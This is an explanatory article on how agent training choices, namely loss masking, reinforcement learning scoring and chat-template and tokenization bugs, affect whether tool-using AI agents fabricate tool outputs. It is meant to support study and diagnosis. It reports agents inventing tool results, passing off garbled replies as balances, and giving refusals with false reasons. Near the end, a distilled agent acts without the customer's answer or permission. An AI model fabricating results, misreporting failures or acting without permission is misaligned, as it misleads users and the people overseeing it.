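# How training choices affect whether AI agents fabricate tool outputs

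## Agent transcripts, training losses and fabricated tool results

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command line. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, detects a tool request in that text, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. An agent fabricates a tool output when it presents something as a tool's result that no tool returned, such as a share price it never looked up or the result of a test it never ran. The user often sees only the final answer, where an invented price looks the same as a real one.

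An agent's transcript combines text the model wrote and text that tools returned in a single sequence, so developers who train on transcripts must decide which text the model should learn to produce. This decision, the content of the training examples, and the behavior that scoring rewards may each teach the model to write tool results itself or discourage it from doing so.

### A transcript and its authors

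A transcript, or trajectory, is the full record of a run. The short one below is based on an example in NVIDIA's *Multi-Turn Agent (Tool-Calling) SFT with NeMo AutoModel*, a guide to training a small open model to use tools.

| Part | Content | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A question about Apple's current share price | The user |
| Tool call | `get_stock_price`, with the symbol `AAPL` | The model |
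| Observation | `{"price": 150.75}` | The tool (the harness inserted it) |
| Answer | Apple's share price is $150.75 | The model |

An observation is text that a tool or environment returned. Action tokens are the tokens that the model wrote, here the call and the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). Any reasoning the model writes before it calls a tool also counts as action tokens. Longer runs repeat the two middle steps many times.

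The column on the right is for human readers. The model receives the transcript as a single sequence of tokens. Tokens also mark the borders between turns, including the turn-end token that the model writes to hand over to the tool or the user. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token given the sequence so far. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Training raises the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The penalty at each position, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, so the loss is 0.22 for a token given 80 percent probability and 4.6 for a token given 1 percent.

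Pretraining, the first and largest stage, applies this to whole documents. In many of them two parties alternate: a manual shows a command and then its output, a forum post includes an error message under the code that caused it, and the documentation of a web service shows a request followed by a sample response. The model learns to continue all of this text. If the transcript above breaks off after the call, the obvious continuation for a pretrained model is an opening brace, the word "price", a colon and a number. The model can get the form right because it has seen many such replies, but it would have to guess the number because today's price is not in the text.

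NVIDIA's guide shows how a model can behave before it is trained to use tools. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model that had only been pretrained, received the question about Apple and a description of the tool. It never called the tool. It wrote a line about looking up the price, then repeated the code of a web page that listed Apple's share price as $135.00 until it reached the length limit. The output is a passable continuation of a document, though it is useless as an agent's answer.

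Terminal output is easier to predict than a share price. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability Qwen3-8B assigned to the real output in other agents' command-line sessions, before the study trained the model further. On one set of tasks the loss was 0.29 per token, or a typical probability of about 75 percent for each token. The probability is high partly because terminals repeat commands and file names that are already on the screen.

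Researchers also deliberately use language models to imitate tools. *PhGPO* (2026), a method for training agents on long chains of tool calls, runs no real tools. Instead, a large Qwen model receives each call and writes a short text that resembles a real return value. *Gecko* (2026) tests how well simulated outputs can replace real ones. An automatic judge recognised 96.7 percent of correct solutions when it saw the outputs of real tools and 91.3 percent when a language model had written the outputs. It caught 87.5 percent of wrong solutions in both cases. In both systems, the model writes tool outputs because the designers asked it to, so nobody is misled, and the results don't show what the same model would do unasked.

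### How later training shapes the model's part

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a smaller set of examples that show the desired behaviour. For agents, these are usually transcripts from a stronger model or a person. A loss mask, a list with one weight per token, determines which tokens count toward the loss. A token with weight zero stays in the context, but the model isn't trained to produce it. NVIDIA's recipe gives weight to the model's calls and answers but not to requests and observations, so in one sample transcript the model is trained to produce only 127 of 502 tokens. A model trained this way on the Apple example still reads the 150.75 and learns to copy it into the answer.

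Reinforcement learning trains on scores instead of finished examples. The agent attempts a task, a checker scores the outcome, and training makes the tokens of good attempts more probable and those of poor attempts less probable. GRPO, a common method, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Shrivastava and colleagues used 16 attempts per task and a score of 1 if the final tests passed, 0 if they did not. If four attempts pass, the average is 0.25, and training strengthens those four and weakens the other twelve. If all sixteen fail, every score equals the average and the task contributes no signal. Each attempt gets a single score, which training applies to every action token in it. If an attempt contains an invented reading but passes the tests, training makes the invented reading more probable along with the commands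 that solved the task.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, uses pairs of responses to the same situation and makes the response marked as better more likely relative to the other. In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combined DPO with supervised fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned a model on examples in which it switches tools or turns to the user when a call is not possible. Then they sampled several responses from that model at a given step, had an evaluator sort them, and built pairs that ranked a correct call above a switch or a question, and either of these above a faulty call. The pairs don't show what should come after a call, so the effect of such training on invented results needs to be measured separately.

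### Fabricated results and faulty calls

Three different faults can lead an agent to give the user a false share price. In the simplest case, the model writes the tool call and, instead of stopping, writes `{"price": 148.20}` where the tool's reply belongs. It then answers $148.20. This is a self-written tool turn, and the text inside it is a fabricated observation. An agent prompt printed in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists "Hallucinating tool call results inline" among the errors to avoid, with passing the turn as the remedy.

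A model can also fabricate a result without forging tool text, by claiming in its own turn something that no tool call returned. For example, it might say that a share price is $148.20 when no tool ran, or correctly report the $150.75 a tool returned but add that the share has risen two percent since yesterday.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, counted runs in which the answer reported tool results although no tool had produced any output. Across 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shop tools, the share of such runs ranged from zero to 42.5 percent. Much of this came from the harness, which did not stop the model after a tool call and, when the same output contained a call and a final answer, kept the answer and dropped the call. Of the 469 runs by proprietary models in which no tool ran, 462 had a call and a final answer in the same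 output. Because Gurram's rule checks only the answer and whether a tool ran, it cannot distinguish a model that went straight to the answer from one that wrote the tool's reply first, and a single run can contain both faults. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Gurram limits the rates to this one harness.

The remaining case begins with a call that is in order. The harness runs it, and the tool returns an error, an empty field or garbled characters. The model answers $148.20 all the same. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built a test around this moment by forcing the call and making sure that the reply was unusable. In their example a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns an unreadable string. They sort the answers under four labels:

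- An honest report withholds the balance and gives the unreadable reply as the reason.
- An unfaithful refusal withholds it too, with a false reason, for instance that the agent has no access to balances.
- A hedged answer passes a value on with a warning.
- A fabrication gives a value with no warning, and it makes no difference whether the model invented $4,182.30 or copied the garbled string as if it were a balance.

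Under one deployment-style prompt, 14.1 percent of the answers were fabrications or unfaithful refusals. A value invented after a failed call is a type of unsupported claim, but it needs its own name because the model can see the failure in the transcript and should report it, rather than make the call as it should when it hasn't yet tried the tool.

Tool-call hallucination is a fault in the model's request to a tool. Xu and colleagues distinguish four forms, all of which could occur in the Apple example. The model may call a tool that does not exist or has nothing to do with share prices. It may repeat a call after it already has the reply. It may leave out the symbol or write the call in a broken format. Finally, if the user asks about "my employer's shares", the model may fill in `AAPL` without any basis, and the tool then returns a genuine price for the wrong company.

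In one paper, the tool hallucination rate is the number of faulty calls divided by all calls in a task, averaged over tasks. A task without any calls counts as zero, so a model that never calls a tool and makes up every result would get a perfect score. The literature uses "tool hallucination" for several different faults, so a reported reduction means little unless the reader knows which ones the study counted.

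### What the measures record

Later sections rely on four measurements. The first is the teacher-forced loss on observations. The tester feeds the model a recorded transcript and measures the probability it assigns to each token of the tool's text, without letting it write anything. Shrivastava and colleagues did this on 2,168 transcripts from a larger model. The second is the free-running rate of self-written tool turns. The model writes on its own, nothing stops it after a tool call, and the tester counts how often it continues with a tool's reply.

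Measuring the rate of unsupported claims requires comparing the final answer with what the tools returned. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) mark the parts of an answer that contradict the tool's output, add content the output doesn't support, or refer to an action no available tool can perform. They also label answers that leave out something the user needed, which is an error but not a fabrication. According to them, most benchmarks for tool use check only the tool call and not the final answer. Task success is the share of tasks the agent solves, as judged by software tests, the resulting state of a database or a reference answer.

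Teacher-forced loss measures how well a model predicts the text of a tool's turn once that turn has begun, so a low loss doesn't show that the model will fabricate tool output. A model could give 90 percent probability to every token in that turn and still end its own turn after practically every call. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) train models to predict terminal output and assume that a deployed agent never generates any. That may well be right for their agents, but only a free-running test could show it. A model that predicts tool output poorly can still fabricate it, as the web page with the $135.00 shows.

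The free-running rate also has a weakness, because it depends on where the harness stops generation. A harness that stops at the end of the tool call will record no self-written tool turns, even from a model that would otherwise write one every time. Gurram found a similar difference in how often models call tools at all. Qwen2.5-14B called them in 61 percent of runs in his text-based harness, and in 93.5 percent when it used its built-in function-calling format.

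A model can get better at tasks without getting better at predicting what its tools will return. With GRPO alone, Shrivastava and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B from 34.2 to 54.9 percent on held-out tasks, while its loss on terminal output hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues found that prediction could even get worse as task success rose. Fine-tuning only on action tokens raised Qwen3-8B from 2.7 to 9.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and Qwen3-4B from 1.2 to 4.5 percent. But on 300 held-out transcripts, this kind of fine-tuning left the model worse at predicting most of the terminal's output than it had been before.

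Success scores can also hide fabrication. Gurram scored the same 306 runs of Gemini-2.0-Flash twice. A text match against reference answers passed 63.4 percent of them, while a strict check of the calls, their arguments, the resulting state and the reported values passed 5.6 percent. The references only described the task, so an answer that named the right city could pass with invented weather. A better checker can catch this, but it doesn't help when tools are broken. If no call can return the price, an honest failure report and an invented price of $148.20 both count as unsolved, so training that turns one into the other doesn't change the success rate.

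## Masking tool outputs in supervised fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a model on agent transcripts usually mask every tool output from the training loss. Many practitioners treat this as a safeguard and warn that a model trained on tool outputs will learn to invent them. The warning is plausible because the loss on unmasked outputs trains the model to predict them, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

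### The weighted loss

For each transcript, the training program computes a weighted average:

loss = Σ wᵢ · (−log pᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given all the tokens before it, and wᵢ is the weight of that token in the loss mask. Action tokens have weight 1, and tokens in the user's request have weight 0. Observation tokens have weight 0 in action-only fine-tuning, or a positive weight λ if the developer wants the model to learn them too. Zhang and colleagues tried values of λ between 0.05 and 2 in this formula. At λ = 1, their default for training on observations, a token of terminal output counts as much as a token of the agent's own command.

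A hypothetical transcript has 300 action tokens with a mean loss of 0.5 and 245 observation tokens with a mean loss of 1.2. The losses are made up, but the share of observation tokens, about 45 percent, matches the 50,000 terminal transcripts that Zhang and colleagues used. The action tokens contribute 300 × 0.5 = 150 to the summed loss, and the observation tokens contribute 245 × 1.2 = 294 before weighting.

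| Weight on observations (λ) | Summed loss | Sum of weights | Average loss | Share of the sum from observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (masked) | 150 | 300 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 223.5 | 361.25 | 0.62 | 33% |
| 1 (unmasked) | 444 | 545 | 0.81 | 66% |

Without a mask, about two thirds of the summed loss comes from text that the deployed agent should never write. All three rows describe the same model and transcript, so the rise from 0.50 to 0.81 doesn't mean the model has become worse. For the same reason, a developer can't compare the loss curves of masked and unmasked runs.

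The share also depends on how predictable the tool is. The observations in the example would supply about a third of the unmasked sum, instead of two thirds, at the 0.29 per token that Shrivastava and colleagues measured on terminal sessions. Search results and web pages are harder to predict, so they would probably supply a larger share.

Removing the mask also reduces the weight of every existing target by 45 percent, because the loss is divided by the sum of weights. Each action token makes up 1/300 of the average with the mask and 1/545 without it. A comparison of two finished models cannot easily separate the effect of this reduction from the effect of adding a new training target. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) writes its loss as a plain sum, so the action tokens would keep their full weight if someone unmasked the observations.

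### What a masked observation still does

In the Apple example, a model trained with a mask can predict the price in its answer well only by finding it in the observation. Training on the answer therefore also changes how the model represents the tool's text. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson et al., 2025) describes the general case, in which training changes the model's representation of a masked token only in ways that help it predict later, unmasked tokens. In this way, an agent can learn which file an error message refers to, or whether a test has passed, without being trained to write error messages and test reports.

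The masked loss is the same whether the model gives "price" a 90 percent or a 1 percent probability after the opening brace of the tool's reply, so it doesn't penalise a model for writing `{"price": 148.20}` itself. A model that learned in pretraining to follow a sample request with a sample response can still do so after fine-tuning, unless training on action tokens suppresses this behaviour as a side effect. Such side effects do occur, because the same parameters produce the predictions at every position. For example, action-only fine-tuning made Zhang and colleagues' models worse at predicting terminal output, although no term in the loss rewarded this.

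The usual mask also depends on who wrote a token, not on whether it is true. If an answer in a training transcript gives the correct share price but adds an invented two percent rise, the whole answer has weight 1, and the model learns the unsupported claim along with the price. The model also learns from an invented tool reply if the model that produced the transcript wrote the reply inside its own turn and the training program counts that turn as the agent's text. Developers have to remove such examples from the data, because masking observations does not exclude them.

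### How the convention developed

Zhang and colleagues cite the agent fine-tuning papers FireAct (2023), AgentTuning (2024) and Agent-FLAN (2024) for the convention of computing the loss only on the assistant's output and keeping observations as context. They describe AgentTuning and Agent-FLAN as representative of pipelines that do this. In their view, the convention assumes that an agent gains nothing from learning to predict the feedback it reads, and they say that researchers have rarely tested this assumption.

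In *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025) train a small model to imitate a larger one. They label each token in a transcript as either reasoning, action or observation. The small model learns to match the larger model's next-token probabilities on reasoning and actions, with a separate loss term for each. Observations carry no loss. In their comparison of agent frameworks, they list Toolformer, a language model trained to call tools, among those without this kind of supervision by segment.

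Liu and colleagues give two reasons for leaving observations out. First, an observation is feedback from the environment, not part of the behaviour the small model should copy. Second, they want to keep the model from overfitting by memorising particular observations. In the Apple example, an overfitted model would predict a price of 150.75 on any day. They mention an additional loss on observations as an optional extension, but they leave observations out in all their reported experiments, so their results don't measure the effect of the exclusion.

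Developers of agents that work with images use the same mask. Guo and colleagues' model, CodeVision, writes code that rotates, flips or crops a picture before it answers a question about it. They fine-tuned it on about 5,000 transcripts generated with GPT-5. They computed the loss on the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answers, but not on user messages or tool returns. During this stage, the training program inserts the results that the tools returned when the researchers built the dataset instead of running the tools again, so the model still learns to react to genuine outputs.

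*FaithEyes* (2026) describes a similar agent, fine-tuned on 457,000 examples. The mask covers the images the tools return, the text output of the program that runs the agent's code, and a second agent's verdict on whether the images help. Its stated purpose is to teach the model to produce code and answers instead of predicting feedback. A second rule masks some of the model's own text. In some examples, the agent makes a deliberately wrong call and then corrects it. Only the response to the last call carries loss, so the model can read the mistake and the correction without learning to make a mistake first. *FaithEyes* calls both rules essential for a stable start to training. The second rule shows that developers can mask any text they want a model to read but not imitate, including the model's own.

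Training libraries now offer the mask as a setting. NVIDIA turns it on by default in its agent recipe, on the grounds that the model should never learn to predict the environment. The program replaces each masked token's training label with −100, which excludes the token from the loss. Developers can also restrict the loss to the last assistant turn, or exclude the agent's reasoning from the loss while keeping it in the context. The loss includes reasoning by default, so a model trained on transcripts with written reasoning also learns to write it.

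A masking setting can fail without the developer noticing. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives an example from TRL, Hugging Face's training library. TRL's option for training only on the assistant's text relies on markers in the chat template, the script that turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens. According to Verma, the Qwen3.5 models' template lacks these markers. Depending on the version, TRL then either stops with an error or gives every token a weight of zero, and the model learns nothing useful. With the option off, the model trains on everything, including requests and tool results. Verma recommends checking before each run that some tokens have weight 1 and all tool results have weight 0, and reading one decoded example with its mask. Even errors limited to the tokens at the border of a turn can affect whether a model stops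 after a tool call.

### Does unmasked training cause fabrication?

Verma's book, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, states without qualification the common warning that training on the environment's tokens teaches a model to hallucinate them. In the chapter on fine-tuning a web agent, Verma expects such a model to invent page contents, field values and confirmation screens instead of calling the tool and reading the reply. The loss would still fall smoothly, so the developer would see no sign of the problem. An earlier chapter also advises against training on these tokens in reinforcement learning, but for a different reason, which is that rewarding or discouraging text the model didn't choose produces meaningless updates.

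The chapters that make the claim explain how to build and check a mask, but they don't compare masked and unmasked runs or count invented outputs. Verma promises in the introduction that every number in the book comes with an evidence tag and a reference to the run behind it, but the claim about hallucination has no number. As printed, it is a practitioner's judgement, though it may well reflect experience with failed runs.

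Part of the claim follows from the formula, since training on observations raises the probability of the tool's text in the tool's position. But the model only reaches that position if it keeps generating after its call. Unmasked training still includes the action tokens in the loss, so if these include the end-of-turn token, the model learns to end its turn after a call, as it does in masked training. Fabrication becomes more likely if the model has learned this poorly.

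Unmasked training could also lead to unsupported claims in the answer. If many transcripts contain the same observation, such as a share price of 150.75, the model may learn it and later state it without calling the tool. Liu and colleagues want to avoid this overfitting. How often it happens would depend on how repetitive the data is. Masking wouldn't prevent it completely, because the answers in those transcripts repeat the price and still contribute to the loss.

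A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same transcripts, masking tool outputs from the loss for only one copy, and compare how often each writes its own tool turns during free-running generation. A limited search found no such experiment, only comparisons of masked and unmasked training that measure other outcomes.

Zhang and colleagues' design comes closest, because their main fine-tuning runs use the same transcripts, starting models and number of steps, and differ only in the mask. Immediately after fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B solved 4.5 percent of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with masked observations and 4.4 percent with unmasked ones. Qwen3-8B solved 9.2 percent with the mask and 7.9 percent without it, each with a standard error of 0.5 points. If unmasked training had led these agents to routinely write terminal output themselves instead of waiting for it, their scores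 would probably have dropped much more. The scores can't rule out a milder effect, which the harness or the final tests could hide.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on observations alone, with no loss on the agent's own text. That model solved no tasks, whereas the untrained model had succeeded in 2.7 percent of attempts. Observation-only training after ordinary action-only fine-tuning also reduced the success rate to zero. Training on tool text can therefore destroy a model's ability to act if nothing counterbalances it, which gives Verma's warning some support. But the scores don't show what the models wrote instead, which may have been terminal output or commands the harness couldn't read. The model trained on both kinds of text kept most of its ability, so the loss on action tokens appears to prevent the collapse.

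Krasser (2024), in *Impact of prompt masking on LLM agent planning performance*, compared the two kinds of loss for an agent's planner, the component that writes a short description of the next step and chooses a tool to carry it out. The tool turns the description into concrete actions and returns an observation, sometimes in summarised form. Each training example has a prompt, which includes the earlier steps and their observations, and a completion, which is the planner's next decision. Krasser trained one planner on the completions only and another on both prompts and completions, on the idea that a model might choose better steps if it also learned how earlier tasks and observations are related.

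Both planners then worked in a simulated environment, with a GPT-4 planner for reference. Averaged over 12 evaluation runs, the pass rate was 0.85 for the planner trained only on completions, 0.88 for the one trained on the full text, and 0.90 for the GPT-4 planner. The average rate of bad tasks was 0.14 for the completion-only planner and 0.12 for the full-text planner. The p-values were 0.10 for the difference in pass rate and 0.22 for the difference in bad tasks, so Krasser concluded provisionally that the mask made no significant difference in this environment. With so few runs, a small benefit or harm would be easy to miss.

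The result is also limited as evidence about fabrication. Krasser's mask covers the whole prompt, including the instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking observations. The evaluation also didn't count invented observations, although the simulator deliberately left out some observations or returned only parts of them, which would have given a planner prone to filling gaps many chances to do so. The result still weighs against a strong version of the warning, since a planner that no longer relied on its tools' outputs would be unlikely to have come within 0.02 of GPT-4.

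### Reading text without learning to write it

Wang and colleagues tested the assumption behind masking in a setting that didn't involve agents. They wanted models that can recognise toxic or protected text without producing it. They compared ordinary training with masking the risky tokens, as developers do with observations, and with using an unlikelihood loss, which penalises the model for giving those tokens a high probability.

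In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B, a small open model, on about four billion tokens. They mixed in about 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that the model's original developers would have filtered out as toxic. A classifier rated the toxicity of each sentence, and for the masked version they computed no loss on sentences rated definitely or possibly toxic. They then had the models continue 2,000 prompts and scored the toxicity of the results. To test whether the models could recognise toxicity, they also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations and checked whether it could tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

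Ordinary training on the toxic text led to clearly more toxic output than any other method, including masking. The masked model was also better at recognising toxicity than the model trained on everything. The same pattern remained after the researchers fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. However, in a smaller series with increasing amounts of toxic text, the masked model's output also became more toxic, though much less so than under ordinary training.

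The second experiment is easier to compare with an agent that repeats what it has read. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on short answers about fictitious authors and masked only the authors' names. They then asked questions containing the names, and GPT-4o judged the replies. A "partly correct" reply gave some correct information that wasn't in the question.

| Training | Replies containing an author's name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
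|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Loss on all tokens | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The masked model had learned facts about people it hardly ever named. When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, it began with "She" and mentioned her chick lit books, while the model trained on all tokens began with her name. Masking lowered the share of fully correct replies by about seven percentage points compared with ordinary training.

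Names became this rare even though the masked loss never penalised them. Wang and colleagues conclude that when training stops rewarding certain tokens, that can be enough to make a model less likely to write them. This is probably because the other tokens still carried loss. Some training answers open with a name, and the model learned nothing from those positions. Others open with words such as "Having been" or "Some of", and training made these openings more probable. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so names became less probable. A mask can therefore suppress text indirectly if the training data contains an unmasked alternative for the same kind of position.

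The comparison between 34.3 and 4.1 percent supports a moderate version of the warning, that a model writes a kind of text more often if that text was included in the loss than if it was masked. But the model trained on names still used them less often than the untrained model, which copied them from the questions. A habit from earlier training can be stronger than the effect of either masking text or training on it.

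The effect on agents is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The names appeared within answers the model was learning to write, so the loss applied to positions where the model would later generate text. Training on observations, by contrast, mostly applies the loss to positions that the harness fills when the agent is deployed. The experiments also used a single model with one billion parameters and no tools.

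The penalty suppressed names slightly more than the mask did, but in the toxicity experiment the penalised model was worse at predicting harmless text. Its perplexity on non-toxic Reddit posts was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for the masked model (lower perplexity means better prediction). Penalising tool outputs instead of masking them could cause another problem for agents, because their answers have to repeat what the tool returned. The penalty would make "150.75" less probable in the tool's turn while the ordinary loss makes it more probable in the answer a few tokens later, and the two could interfere. A developer can avoid this conflict by instead training the model to produce the token that ends its turn after a finished tool call.

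## Learning where the model's turn ends

After a tool call, the model has to write the turn-end token. Text generation stops there, and the harness runs the tool. If the model writes anything else, generation continues where the tool's output belongs, and the model may fabricate that output because it learned in pretraining that a response often follows a request.

The model has to end its turn after every tool call. If it does so 99 percent of the time, an agent that makes 20 calls has an 18 percent chance of continuing past at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰, if the calls are independent). At 99.9 percent, the chance is 2 percent. Yet the turn-end token hardly affects the average loss. In a call of 21 tokens, giving that token a probability of only 50 percent adds 0.69 / 21, or about 0.03, to the average, which is too little to notice on a loss curve.

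### A tool call, token by token

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), an article on training agents with reinforcement learning, shows the token numbers of a calculator call in the format of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models. In the example, the user has asked what 2+2 is. The table lists the tokens in the order the model reads them, with the correct loss mask beside three faulty ones.

| Tokens | Content | Correct mask | Turn-end token masked | Tool header included | Shifted two tokens early |
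|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 151644, 77091, 198 | Header of the model's turn | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 151657 | Tag that opens the call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 tokens, from 198 to 95642 | The call in JSON: calculator, "2+2" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 151658 | Tag that closes the call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 151645 | Turn-end token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 198, 151644, 872, 198, 27, 14172, 9655, 397 | Header of the tool's turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
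| 19 | The result, "4" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 198, 522, 14172, 9655, 29, 151645 | End of the tool's turn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harness supplies the header of the model's turn. The model then writes 21 tokens, from the opening tag to the turn-end token, and the harness inserts the tool's turn. The tool's turn opens like a user's turn, then has a tag that marks a tool response. Each of the two call tags is a single special token, but the response tag is four ordinary tokens, so the model can write it like any other text. Both the model's turn and the tool's turn end with token 151645, so a program can't build the mask by searching for that token alone.

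If the mask leaves out the turn-end token, the model learns to write calls but is not trained to stop after them. A model that already follows instructions usually ends its turns and will probably keep doing so, although training on other tokens can weaken the habit. A model that has only been pretrained may not have this habit. Before fine-tuning, NVIDIA's model in the share-price example wrote until it reached its 256-token limit. Fine-tuning with this mask could teach it to call the tool, but it might still keep writing after the call.

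Including the tool header in the loss trains the model to follow its own turn-end token with the opening of a tool's reply. This does little harm while generation stops at the turn-end token. If the serving program is set to stop at a different token, the model writes the header and then makes up a result. The error also lowers the mean loss without improving the calls, because the header is the same after every call and the model soon predicts it almost perfectly. If the call's 21 tokens have a mean loss of 0.5, adding the header's eight tokens with a loss near zero reduces the mean to 10.5 / 29, or 0.36.

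A mask that sits two tokens early drops both the closing tag and the turn-end token, and trains the model on header tokens that the harness will supply anyway. The model may then finish the JSON without closing the call, so the harness has no complete call to run. A mask that sits late keeps the turn-end token but drops the opening tag. Small shifts can happen because the output at each position predicts the next token, so the training program has to move the mask by one position to match. If the program skips this step, the mask lands one token late, and if it moves the mask twice, the mask lands one token early and drops the turn-end token.

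All these effects follow from how the loss works. They are predictions, not measured rates of fabrication.

### Templates and padding

Qwen3.5's chat template lacks the markers that TRL needs to find the model's text. According to Verma, the Qwen team rejected outside contributions that would have added them, because it considers masking the job of the training framework. Developers therefore have to edit the template themselves. If they put the closing marker directly after the model's text and before the turn-end token, the mask covers the whole call except the token that should end it. Most of the checks Verma recommends would miss this, because the mask has the right length, some tokens have weight 1, and all tool results have weight 0. Only one check, letting the model generate freely and seeing whether its output parses, might reveal the problem.

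In a chapter on the missing markers, "The Masking Bug That Silently Kills SFT", Verma warns that the loss curve "can even look plausible" when the mask excludes every token. The chapter doesn't report a particular run, any loss values, or how someone discovered the fault. The warning is also puzzling, because if every token has zero weight in the loss, the average loss is zero divided by zero. The program should then report an undefined value or, if it guards against this, a constant zero. A smoothly falling curve better fits the opposite mistake, in which the developer turns masking off and the model trains on tool results too.

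Verma cites a run log as the source for a related failure. An image-reading model and its training program handled image tokens differently, so the training targets no longer lined up with the tokens the model saw. The loss looked roughly plausible, but the model's output was broken, which revealed the fault. The fix was to check, before training, that both handled special tokens the same way.

Padding can also remove the turn-end token from the loss. Sequences in a batch must be the same length, so the program adds padding tokens to the shorter ones and gives those tokens zero weight in the loss. Some tokenizers have no padding token, and a developer may reuse the turn-end token instead. If the program identifies padding by token ID, it will also mask the turn-end tokens that mark real turn endings. Developers can avoid this by using a separate padding token or by masking only the positions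 after the real text ends.

Padding can also enter the loss by mistake. Verma cites a report from the issue tracker of veRL, a reinforcement learning library, in which this happened whenever an agent had not written an end token. The fix Verma gives is to exclude every token that has the padding token's number, but this would also mask turn-end tokens if they share that number.

### Text decoded and tokenized again

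In reinforcement learning, the harness has to convert the model's tokens into text to check for a tool call. Hugging Face explains that the training loop goes wrong if it stores the conversation as text and tokenizes all of it again at the end, because different token sequences can produce the same text. A model might write "hello" as "he" and "llo", while the tokenizer encodes it as a single token. Parsing a call and writing it out again can also change the JSON spacing, the order of the arguments or the capitalization of "False".

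Training then applies to tokens the model never generated, and the mask may no longer line up with the tokens. If the second tokenization splits one token into two, a mask recorded during the run ends one token early and misses the turn-end token. If it merges two tokens into one, the mask extends into the tool's header. A developer can recompute the mask from the new text, but this needs separate code for each model family because each template marks the borders between turns differently. Hugging Face describes the symptoms as occasional spikes in the loss with no obvious cause and, eventually, an error about mismatched shapes.

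Its solution is never to re-encode tokens that the program has decoded. The loop keeps the sampled tokens in a buffer and uses the decoded text only to choose and run the tool. As the buffer grows, the mask gains a 1 for every token the model sampled and a 0 for every token the harness inserted. The turn-end token gets a 1 because the model sampled it. If the model runs on and invents a tool result, those tokens also get 1s.

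When a run reaches the length limit in the middle of a turn, that turn has no turn-end token, and this loop doesn't add one. Some other systems, which use hand-written formatting code for each model family, do add one. They have to give it weight 0 because the model didn't generate it.

The loop still has to put the tool's result into the right format, so it formats a dummy conversation with and without a tool message and keeps the tokens that the longer version adds at the end. This works only if adding the message leaves all earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and all but Qwen3 met this condition. Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning block before a call only if the call is the last message. Adding the tool's reply removes the block, so the loop cuts a few tokens too late and loses the start of the tool's header. A one-line change to the template fixes this.

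Supervised fine-tuning on another model's transcripts requires tokenizing them again, because the student model has its own tokenizer and template. Verma advises developers to label each span as the agent's or the environment's while assembling the transcript, instead of inferring the boundaries from the finished text. The labels then stay correct even if the number of tokens changes.

### Removing the loss from the call tags

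*Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model isn't trained on where a tool call starts and ends. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own transcripts and a teacher model scores each token. Training raises a token's probability if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it if the teacher gives it a lower one. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and tested it on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company.

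One version removed the loss from the tags that open and close a call but kept it on the JSON in between. The student wrote 15,441 complete calls in the test, and 4,424 (29 percent) contained invalid JSON. The other version removed the loss from the whole call, including the tags, and 33 of 11,905 calls (0.3 percent) were invalid.

This result measures malformed calls, not fabricated results. The tags are also different from the turn-end token, which the tag mask left in the loss. The gap may exist because the student could already write valid calls. Masking the whole call would mostly preserve this ability, while masking only the tags lets training change the JSON without adjusting the tags to match. Kong and colleagues conclude only that such masks affect how a student constructs calls. The two versions also differ in more than the JSON, because an unclosed tag from the student could extend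 the whole-call mask into later text.

Even with valid JSON, the student solved only 3.0 percent of the customer-service attempts when the mask covered the whole call and 4.9 percent when it covered only the tags, compared with 41.5 percent before any training. Both versions had stopped waiting for the customer to reply. In nearly every turn where they asked the customer for something, they also called a tool.

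The same problem appeared without either mask. In one transcript, a student trained on ALFWorld asked for the customer's user ID but, in the same turn, looked up an example ID from the tool's description, and the customer never received the question. After training, 94.3 percent of this student's turns that contained a request also contained a call, up from 0.04 percent before. A language model reviewed the transcripts and found that 55.8 percent included a call that depended on an answer or permission the customer had not yet given. Human reviewers agreed with it on 118 of the 120 calls they checked.

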